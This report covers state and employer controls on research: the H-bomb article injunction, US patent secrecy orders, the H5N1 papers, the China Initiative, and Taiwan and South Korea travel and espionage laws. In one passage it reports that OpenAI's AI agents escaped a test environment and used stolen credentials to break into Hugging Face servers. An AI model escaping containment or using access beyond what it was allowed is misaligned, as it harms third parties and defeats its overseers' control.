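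He said the Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why publishing them would harm national security, and no specific statute had covered them. He called the statute the most vital difference, but wrote that he would have stopped the article without one. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

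Warren was reluctant to block publication, so he first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives. They did not agree to it, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a full trial.

The injunction bound only the magazine, its staff and its agents, and other people soon tried to show that the secret was already public. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter and several more threatened to.

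The government gave up, and the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive printed Morland's article in November. To keep the secret, officials would have had to find and sue every newspaper planning to print it. By suing The Progressive, they had also alerted the public that there was a secret worth looking for.

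When the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, his answer was classified, and the magazine's side was not allowed to read it. The government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on whether a private person's ideas can be born secret, as the Act still provides.

### Secret patents

The government has had much more lasting success with inventors, because anyone who wants a US patent has to describe the invention to the Patent and Trademark Office. The office normally publishes the description, but the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials stop that with a secrecy order.

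The US Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out two routes to a secrecy order. If the government has a property interest in the invention, usually because it paid for the research, the agency concerned only has to think that publication "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the Commissioner of Patents first shows the defence agencies any application that might be harmful to publish. If one of them concludes that publication "would" be harmful, the commissioner must issue the order.

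The inventor then may not publish or disclose the invention, or any important information about it, and can't get the patent. Deliberately breaking the order can bring up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The US Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires even inventors without an order to get a licence if they want to apply for a patent abroad within six months of applying in the United States. This gives officials time to look at the application before a foreign patent office does.

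USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes three types of secrecy order, not all of which impose total silence. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the inventor apply for patents in certain countries. Another treats the invention like other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases.

An order lasts a year, but the agency that asked for it can have it renewed annually without limit. The inventor can petition to have it changed or lifted, but the patent office sends the petition to the defence agency to decide. An appeal goes to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the patent office, so complaints are first heard by officials of the same government that imposed the order.

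Inventors can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order did, and for any government use of the invention, but the process is slow. They can apply to the agency that wanted the secrecy once the patent office has told them that it would otherwise have granted the patent. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. China's reported travel approval list includes no comparable compensation for an engineer who loses a job abroad.

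FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, from the Federation of American Scientists, publishes the patent office's figures:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors | In force at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 0 | 6,471 |

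The latest total appears to be 6,543 orders, for fiscal 2025. It comes from a weaker source, the patent video *Your patent sucks*, which also counts 18 orders on private inventors that year, but it fits the official series. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since, lists 102 new orders and 30 lifted in 2025. Adding the new orders to the 2024 total and subtracting the lifted ones gives 6,543.

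These numbers are tiny compared with the number of applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 orders a year out of 600,000 applications. That is about right for 2020 but far too low for 2024, when roughly one application in 1,700 received an order. The Navy and Air Force asked for most of that year's orders. The figures don't show why the number of orders nearly tripled, or how many concern AI.

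The orders on private inventors are the hardest to reconcile with the rule against prior restraint, since they stop people from disclosing their own work. Aftergood (2007), in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007*, called them a "constitutional anomaly" and noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. One reason may be that inventors choose to apply for a patent. The Act doesn't apply to someone who publishes an idea without seeking a patent, or to a company that keeps it as a trade secret. Many AI developers do one or the other with their training methods.

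### What the wartime orders did

The economist Daniel Gross has studied the effects of using this power on a large scale. During the Second World War the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one application in 25. They covered radar, synthetic rubber and much else, and inventors could not appeal. Almost all the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives of three wartime agencies and matched them to a database of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. The archives also list about 19,000 applications that officials examined but did not make secret. These are a useful comparison group because officials had thought them sensitive enough to consider. Gross left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

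Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Companies with a larger share of their wartime applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small companies and those without a government research contract. A contractor could still sell its secret invention to the military, while a small company without a contract might have spent years on something it could neither sell nor talk about.

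He then looked at later inventions. Sensitive patents tend to be important, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the common end date, which meant that an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 was secret for only a few months. He measured how often later patents cited each patent, compared with others from the same field and year.

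Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Applications that officials had examined but left public showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The gap appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Inventors lost a few years of work building on the secret ideas, but the ideas were not forgotten for good.

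Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from the other patents.

Gross tested for leaks by tracing words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. If secret inventions had leaked, their vocabulary should have spread during the war. But words from secret patents appeared no more often than other new words in the full text of other patents or in the Google Books collection until 1945, when their use jumped.

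This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print, but weaker evidence that they kept them from enemies, because a spy who copied a design wouldn't have published it. Other wartime secrecy rules ended at about the same time and may explain part of the jump. Gross also can't tell whether the affected companies invented less or just stopped applying for patents. He leans towards the first explanation because small companies changed most, although large ones would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

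In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to protect "economic security", meaning the profits of American companies. Companies and lawyers objected that this would drive research away from the patent system. The Act still refers only to national security. Gross's results suggest the objectors were right to worry, at least about smaller firms. A start-up with one good idea for training AI models would be in much the same position as the small wartime companies.

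### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to the journal Science, and a second team with similar results submitted to Nature.

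The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, to review both papers. In December the panel recommended that the journals publish them without certain details of the methods. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the panel had no legal power to make the journals do so.

In March 2012 the panel changed its mind and voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. A World Health Organization meeting had recommended full publication in February, and the revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than the panel had first thought.

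Health officials tracking the virus needed the details that the journals would have left out, so somebody had to decide who could have them and pass them on. Ken Berns, a member of the panel, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed and no agency was willing to take on the job.

The Dutch government then used a power the American panel lacked, and ruled that Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send his final paper to Science, which is based in Washington. European export rules covered technical information about certain viruses, including this one, and treated emailing it outside the EU as an export. They exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, much like the American exclusion for published research. According to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), no European government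 had applied the rules to a scientific paper before.

The decision looks improvised. According to slides from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the American debate surprised the Dutch government, and officials saw an export licence as the only tool available. The decision also came after the methods had left Europe, since editors at Science, the US health institutes that had funded the work and the advisory panel had all seen an earlier version of the paper. The licence requirement could still keep the methods from the public.

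Fouchier at first said he was prepared to publish without a licence, Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted the licence, CIDRAP News reported on 27 April in *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published the paper that June.

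Erasmus went to court anyway, on principle. In September 2013 judges in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to require a licence. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reports that Fouchier was "stunned". The ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

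An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015, finding that the lower court had had nothing to decide because Fouchier had applied for his licence and received it. The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, that the export control system remained in place. Dutch virologists still have no final judgment on whether the exception for basic research would cover future papers.

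Enemark thinks the government's real difficulty was that it could only refuse the licence or allow full publication. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the findings to selected recipients. This would have suited a government that was unsure about the risks. But it would have the problem Berns described, because somebody would still have to choose the recipients and trust them all to keep the secret.

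American policy shifted from controlling publication to controlling funding. From 2013, US health officials had to review certain proposed experiments on dangerous flu viruses before the government paid for them, and later policies extended this review to other possible pandemic viruses. Declining to fund an experiment is easier than suppressing its results and doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The main gap, which Epstein notes, is that even the 2024 version doesn't apply to privately funded research.

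### An AI paper under the same powers

These governments all acted under published laws, and the disputes over the H-bomb article and the bird flu paper took place largely in public. They also acted narrowly. The American government tried to stop one magazine article and the Dutch government briefly held up one paper, whereas China's 2020 directive covered every paper on the origin of COVID-19. The thousands of secrecy orders affect only a very small share of inventors, although that share can rise quickly, as it did in wartime.

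Democratic courts do not reliably block such measures. The US government lost the Pentagon Papers case, but it won its injunction against The Progressive, and the Dutch government won the only ruling on the substance of its case. Other publishers did more than the courts to defeat the US government in the Progressive case, and the Dutch government chose to allow publication.

An attempt to stop an AI paper would face several of the same obstacles. The Atomic Energy Act's definition doesn't cover AI methods, so officials would lack the statute that Warren considered vital. US appeals courts have also treated source code as speech, most clearly in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), so the First Amendment would still protect a training program published as code. And the government would have to show direct and immediate damage, but most training methods become dangerous only if somebody else spends a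 great deal of money applying them.

Warren's argument about unequal mistakes is the best one a government in this position has. If a judge believed that a paper might help someone build an AI system that humans could not control, a few months' delay would seem a minor harm by comparison. But the same reasoning would justify stopping almost any paper if the imagined disaster were large enough. A court would probably want evidence about the particular method, and AI experts would disagree at least as much as the physicists did in 1979.

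Some recent proposals would need powers of this kind, including the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence and the official review of papers that Scher lists as a compliance check. In the United States, such a review would be a prior restraint on a whole field. Congress could try to write a born-secret rule for AI, but it would have little precedent beyond a preliminary ruling that lasted six months.

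Officials would also need to know about a paper before it came out. The Progressive sent its article to the government, inventors file patent applications, and Fouchier announced his results at a conference. An AI researcher can post a paper online in an afternoon without telling anyone first. A government could make review a condition of the grants it gives researchers, as American officials did for work on dangerous viruses. It could not use grants to control the private laboratories that do most of the frontier work. Those laboratories already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a publication rule would most affect universities and the companies that release their work openly.

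## Policing researchers' outside contacts in the United States

Applicants for US research grants have to declare their other jobs and funding, including any from abroad. Between 2018 and 2022, under a programme called the China Initiative, the Justice Department prosecuted professors for not declaring ties to China, though most of the ties were legal.

### The China Initiative

The department launched the programme on 1 November 2018 to counter national security threats from China, according to the law firm Skadden (2022). It targeted hackers, spies, thieves of trade secrets and what it called "non-traditional collectors". The Department of Justice (2021) cited as examples researchers in universities and laboratories who it said were being "coopted" into transferring technology.

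Chinese economic espionage was a real threat, as two convictions in 2021 show. One jury found Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, guilty of trying to steal trade secrets, and another found Xiaorong You guilty of economic espionage. About 80 per cent of the Justice Department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of trade secret cases had some link to China. These percentages are weaker evidence than the convictions because they depend on which cases prosecutors chose to bring, so they don't measure China's share of all theft.

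Most of the cases against professors were about paperwork. Agencies ask about outside jobs and funding to learn whether a foreign government is already paying for the work or expects something in return. An applicant who hides a Chinese salary can face charges of fraud or making false statements. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any technology went to China, so these cases are much easier to bring than espionage cases.

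The Justice Department never gave an official count of China Initiative cases, according to *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, a page by APA Justice, which campaigns for Asian American scientists. For *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), MIT Technology Review reporters built their own database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned research integrity, mainly undisclosed ties. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. That share understates prosecutors' success in court, because many of the other defendants were in China and would probably never face trial.

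The best-known cases against professors ended very differently:

| Scientist | University | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Song Guo Zheng | Ohio State | Pleaded guilty in 2020; 37 months in prison |
| Charles Lieber | Harvard | Convicted in 2021; six months of home confinement |
| Anming Hu | Tennessee | Acquitted in 2021, after a first jury could not agree |
| Gang Chen | MIT | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
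| Feng Tao | Kansas | Convicted on four counts in 2022; judges overturned all of them by July 2024 |

The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, damaged the programme most. A January 2021 indictment accused him of failing to tell the Department of Energy about contracts, appointments and awards from Chinese entities. MIT replied that the largest Chinese agreement was with the university, not him. A year later the government dropped the charges and admitted that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Energy Department officials had reportedly told prosecutors that the forms did not require Chen to disclose those ties.

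These professors were accused in writing, had lawyers and could go before a court with the power to end the case. Engineers on China's travel approval list seem to have none of these protections. But the process was slow. Tao lost his job and waited nearly five years to clear his name.

More scientists lost their jobs because of quieter inquiries by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, than because of the prosecutions. Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Pall of Suspicion* (Science, 2023) that from 2018 the NIH wrote to universities about the foreign ties of 246 scientists, 103 of whom lost their jobs. The NIH can't dismiss a professor, but it can stop funding a university, so universities had a strong reason to act without waiting for a court.

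### Why the department ended it

Matthew Olsen, who led the department's National Security Division, closed the programme on 23 February 2022. Olsen (2022), in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, said genuine security concerns had driven the cases and China's government still posed a threat distinct from others. But he thought grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Universities had told him the grant cases could create a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists.

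The speech didn't mention the department's defeats in court. Roll Call (2022) pointed out that the decision came after the department had lost high-profile cases against scientists of Chinese origin.

Prosecutors could still bring these charges, but Olsen's division would now supervise the academic cases itself. It would consider whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether the case was connected to national or economic security. Scientists who corrected their forms voluntarily would be less likely to face prosecution.

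### What happened to the scientists and their work

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, most often because they feared making a mistake on the forms.

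The survey shows that many scientists were afraid, but not how much of their fear came from the China Initiative. Nobody had asked the same people before 2018, and they had also lived through a rise in anti-Asian violence during the pandemic. Worried scientists may also have been more likely to respond. Chen's case was in the news while the survey was under way.

Xie and colleagues also tracked departures, using the affiliations that authors gave on more than 200 million papers. They identified almost 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75 per cent after the programme began, and by 2021 about two thirds of those leaving went to China.

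This is consistent with the prosecutions driving people out, but departures had been rising for years before 2018. China was also offering scientists more money and better laboratories, and in 2020 the United States restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers, so the figures can't separate the effect of the prosecutions from these other causes.

Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, provide better evidence of the NIH inquiries' effect because they use a comparison group. They followed more than 100,000 US life scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with co-authors in China with those whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere. After the inquiries began, the scientists with co-authors in China became less productive than the others, especially when their output was weighted by citations. The decline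 was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators.

A general shock to American science would have affected both groups, so this is fairly good evidence that the pressure on Chinese ties did harm. But it can't separate the effects of the NIH inquiries from those of the prosecutions, which began in the same year, or from those of other problems specific to China, such as its long border closure during the pandemic.

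Chinese research suffered as well. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) found that the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans fell relative to others. The drop was larger for more productive researchers. An official who wanted to slow Chinese science might count this as a success, but the same policing also reduced the output of scientists in the United States.

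None of these studies measures how much theft the US programme prevented, although that was its purpose. Its most famous conviction was of Lieber, who had concealed his role in a Chinese talent programme while he ran Harvard's chemistry department. The role came with a post at a university in Wuhan. The conviction didn't keep his knowledge in the United States, since he took a full-time post in Shenzhen in 2025.

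### Grant rules and the audit of 30 universities

The disclosure rules remained after the China Initiative ended, and they became stricter. In January 2022 the White House told funding agencies what applicants should disclose and how they could correct mistakes. The CHIPS and Science Act, passed that August, required agencies to bar researchers on federal grants from "malign" foreign talent programmes. In these schemes, a country such as China pays researchers and may expect them to hand over their work or keep the arrangement secret.

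Some members of Congress also wanted to revive the prosecutions. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass it. The following year, House appropriators told the Justice Department to restore the programme.

The Pentagon has pressured universities instead. Under a 2018 law, it keeps a list of foreign institutions that it accuses of making the misuse of US-funded research more likely. The July 2026 version includes about 130 institutions, most of them Chinese, among them the University of Science and Technology of China.

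On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had ordered 30 universities to review their ties with the listed institutions. It gave them until the end of the month to identify the ties, assess whether sensitive research was exposed and end problematic partnerships, and made compliance a condition of future federal research funding. The announcement didn't name the universities, but an official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, according to ABC News' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026).

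Five days before the deadline, the lawyers Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026), in *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, advised the universities to establish what legal authority the request rested on. This suggests that the order did not explain its basis clearly. They also advised against ending foreign relationships automatically.

By October all 30 universities had satisfied the Pentagon. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some of these ended ties, as a precaution, with institutions that were not on the list. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) treats the number as a count of agreements, but the Pentagon's phrase could include several steps towards ending a single agreement.

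Eighty actions across 30 large universities is not many. Before the results came in, Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told the Associated Press that most of the council's members had moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions in the years after the first list appeared. That likely explains the low number. She objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence, and worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships older than the list.

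Suppose an American professor of machine learning has written papers with a colleague at the University of Science and Technology of China. She may still email him and meet him at conferences, as long as she doesn't pass on export-controlled technology. Under the Department of War's 2026 grant rules, joint papers alone are not enough to deny funding for a basic research project. But if their universities run a joint laboratory, her university now has a strong financial reason to close it. She would have no obvious way to appeal, because her university would formally have made the decision.

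The audit involved no prosecutions and, by the Pentagon's account, achieved complete compliance. It is too early to know how it affected research. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) described a "steady erosion" of ties that harms both countries.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

American companies also police their researchers' contacts, for their own reasons. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story of 9 October carried by ABC News, describes a dispute over the limits on such contacts.

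In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

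OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had shared or with whom.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged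 staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can ask an employee to speak to an evaluator and still object to a particular disclosure, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to be honest with the evaluator. Outsiders can't tell whether the disclosures were serious enough to justify dismissal without seeing the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Only Korbak's account, as reported by the Associated Press, links a dismissal to METR.

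The case matters to more than the three people involved because an outside evaluator depends on what employees tell it. If employees now check every message to METR with a lawyer, METR will learn less, even if OpenAI was entirely right about these three.

### How an employer's power differs from a state's

An American private employer needs much less justification than the government to restrict what researchers say. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a company can forbid its staff to discuss confidential work with outsiders. In California, where OpenAI is based, a company can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as its real reason isn't illegal.

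Whistleblower law is the main exception. Since January 2026, a California law has protected safety staff at frontier AI developers when they report a serious danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law probably wouldn't cover a message to METR, which is a private organisation.

But an employer's power mostly ends with the job. OpenAI can't stop Korbak at the border, and California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a rival laboratory could hire him the next day, though he would still have to keep OpenAI's trade secrets. The three researchers also published their side of the story straight away. Companies can still use money to control former staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents threatened people with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped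 the terms after they became public.

The two kinds of power differ less when a state works through employers. A Hangzhou engineer whose company keeps her passport and an American professor whose university closes a joint laboratory both face restrictions that officials wanted and their employers imposed. The professor can at least look up the Pentagon's order and its list of institutions, while the engineer may never learn that officials were involved.

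## Taiwan and South Korea: travel permits and criminal law for engineers in democracies

Taiwan has the closest democratic counterpart to China's travel approvals. Since 28 April 2023, some people who work on "national core key technologies" have needed government permission to visit mainland China, even to change planes there. South Korea lets its engineers travel freely and relies on long prison sentences and court orders that bar them from joining competitors.

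### Whom Taiwan's permit covers

The permit comes from a 2022 amendment to the Cross-Strait Act, Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China. The Mainland Affairs Council, which handles Taiwan's China policy, said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from posing as Hong Kong or other foreign firms to poach talent and steal core technologies (Taipei Times, 2022).

Many people with sensitive knowledge don't need a permit. Taiwan's rules on state-funded core technology projects cover a project only if its results fall under a technology on the government's list and more than half of its budget comes from government bodies. The funding agency convenes at least five experts and officials to decide whether a project qualifies, and the project leader attends to explain the work. If it qualifies, the institution names the leader and everyone who knows the technical secrets. The agency then sends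 the names to the immigration authorities and notifies the people named.

The funding test leaves out many of the engineers Chinese companies most want to hire. TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips, pays for most of its own research, so an engineer who works on its newest manufacturing process can normally fly to Shanghai without government permission. The Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese civil society group, argued in 2021 that the draft covered too few people to curb trade secret theft, according to the Taipei Times.

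The consultancy BowerGroupAsia predicts in *Taiwan Announces First Critical Technologies List* that many firms will try to stay off the list. A firm could do this fairly easily by keeping public money below half of a project's budget.

Under the designation rules, a committee of 21 to 27 people from research agencies, defence and intelligence bodies, universities and industry chooses the technologies. The first list, from December 2023, had 22 entries in fields such as defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security, and the government revised it a year later, according to Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), in *Investing In... 2026*. None of the first 22 was a method for training AI models, and the list affects AI mainly through its semiconductor entries.

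### From application to return

An engineer on one of these projects who wants to attend a conference in Shanghai must apply through the agency that funds the project at least seven working days ahead. A board then decides whether she can go. It includes representatives of the Interior Ministry, the National Security Bureau, the Justice Ministry, the Mainland Affairs Council and other agencies.

The Interior Ministry's permit regulation accepts five reasons for travel:

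- a spouse or close relative whose registered home is in mainland China
- a serious illness or recent death in the family
- a meeting or exchange related to her work
- an event that her institution sends her to or agrees to
- a transfer to a flight or ship to another country

She may not go to China for a holiday, a course or research. In December 2025 the ministry narrowed the family grounds for travel from fourth-degree to third-degree relatives, according to its explanation of the change, so she can no longer go to see a cousin.

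Officers at Taiwan's airports and ports have the names of engineers who need permission to travel to mainland China. If an engineer tries to board a flight to the mainland without permission, officers stop her from leaving and give her a written notice citing the law, under the National Immigration Agency's 2026 procedures. But she can fly to Tokyo and buy a ticket to Shanghai there. Her passport need not show the trip, because Taiwanese visitors enter China on a card that the Chinese authorities issue.

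If the government finds out, she faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or about $65,000 to $325,000 at the exchange rate used in *Rules for travel to China updated* (Chung and Chin, 2023). After an approved trip, she has seven working days to report whether anyone pressed her for secrets, questioned her about her job, offered her a political or military post or tried to give her gifts. Chinese officials reportedly wanted similar briefings from AI executives in 2025, but Taiwan publishes the questions on its reporting form.

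The restriction lasts until three years after an engineer leaves the job or the public funding ends, though during those three years she may apply to go on holiday. The Cross-Strait Act lets agencies extend this period for former officials who handled state secrets, but not for people restricted only because of their work on core technology.

The permit regulation has no appeal clause of its own, so a refused applicant would use the ordinary route, first to the Executive Yuan (Taiwan's cabinet) and then to the administrative courts. In 2024 the Taipei High Administrative Court (臺北高等行政法院) ruled against the plaintiffs in two cases about other parts of the Act. In *111年度訴字第1552號*, the plaintiff had run the Taiwanese office of an institute linked to Beijing's Tsinghua University and challenged a decision by the education ministry. In *112年度簡字第105號*, the job site 104 challenged a fine of NT$200,000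 for carrying a Hong Kong chip firm's vacancies. These cases don't show how judges would treat a refused permit, but in each, more than 15 months passed between the cabinet's rejection of the appeal and the court's judgment. At that pace, an appeal would be decided too late for a conference.

Some evidence exists on how well Taiwan enforces travel permits, but it concerns civil servants. Taiwan's government watchdog, 監察院 (the Control Yuan), found that 55 senior officials without access to secrets had gone to mainland China illegally between January 2013 and February 2024. Another 263 junior officials had broken the milder rules that apply to them. The watchdog censured the cabinet for knowing about the gaps and failing to fix them. The true numbers may be higher, since these figures include only officials whose trips were discovered.

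### Poaching and economic espionage in Taiwan

For engineers at private companies, criminal law matters more than the permit. The 2022 reforms added an offence of economic espionage to the National Security Act. It covers anyone who steals, copies without authorisation or leaks trade secrets of core technologies for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or hostile foreign forces, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026). The penalty is five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. A related offence, with a penalty of three to ten years, applies to people who take such secrets to use them abroad, and neither offence depends on government funding.

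Yang Shih-yu, a Taipei prosecutor who studied the reform at Harvard, says it raised trade-secret protection to the level of national security. The best-known prosecution so far involved a company from Japan, a friendly country. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over secrets of its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. One had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which supplies chipmaking machines, and allegedly got the secrets from former colleagues. Prosecutors asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years, and in December they charged the subsidiary too.

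Chinese companies can also hire engineers to work for them in Taiwan, without anyone crossing the strait. Mainland companies need permission to do business in Taiwan, and since 2022 people who run an unauthorised operation have faced up to three years in prison. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it had looked into more than 100 cases of suspected illegal poaching since the end of 2020.

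Prison sentences can be light. According to a Taiwan High Court judgment of February 2026 (臺灣高等法院, *114年度上易字第899號*), the head of a Beijing chip design company wanted to do research in Taiwan, which bans Chinese investment of this kind. In January 2015 he used a Cayman Islands company to buy the set-top box business of the Taiwanese chip designer Sunplus for NT$330 million. Eleven years after the purchase, the court sentenced another man, Lu Chih-yung, to eight months in prison for his part in the unauthorised business. The Beijing executive is still wanted.

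Taiwanese companies have also worked in China openly. Taiwan's Control Yuan (監察院) opened an inquiry after Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that four Taiwanese technology companies were helping Huawei build chip factories in China. Rules for individual researchers do little to stop a company from selling its services there.

### South Korea: prison terms and court orders

The South Korean Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023) is meant to keep vital technologies from reaching foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge. The industry minister designates "national core technologies". A company needs approval to export a core technology that it developed with state research money, and must report the export of any other core technology.

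The minister can also order a company to stop or reverse an export or a foreign takeover involving a core technology, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The NDRC did something similar to Manus, but the Korean statute explicitly names the power. Companies with core technologies must manage their research staff and have them sign confidentiality agreements. A 2022 law on strategic industries goes further by letting a company have key employees designated as specialists, sign contracts with them that limit their moves to foreign competitors, and ask the government for their border-crossing records if it suspects a leak.

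None of these laws requires an engineer to ask permission before a trip. The justice ministry can bar a criminal suspect from leaving the country during an investigation, for a month at a time. The suspect can file an objection with the minister and challenge the ban in court. Officials may withhold notice of the ban for security or investigative reasons, much as Order No. 841 allows, but in investigations they must give notice once the ban exceeds three months.

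South Korea has made its penalties for leaking industrial technology much tougher. The industry ministry proposed the changes in October 2024 because police were catching more people, The Korea Times (2024) reported, and the National Assembly passed them that December. Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* explains that officials can now make a company submit its technology for assessment and register it if it qualifies, so a company can no longer avoid the rules by not requesting an assessment.

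On 22 July 2025, South Korea raised the maximum fine for leaking a core technology abroad to 6.5 billion won (over $4 million), according to Asia Business Daily's *Fines Up to 6.5 Billion Won for Overseas Leakage*. The minimum prison term is three years. The changes also made convictions easier, because prosecutors no longer have to prove that the accused acted with the purpose of getting the technology used abroad, only that they knew it would be. Courts' sentencing guidelines had already become stricter. Since July 2024 they have recommended up to 18 years in prison for the worst cases, according to Park and Kim's *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea*.

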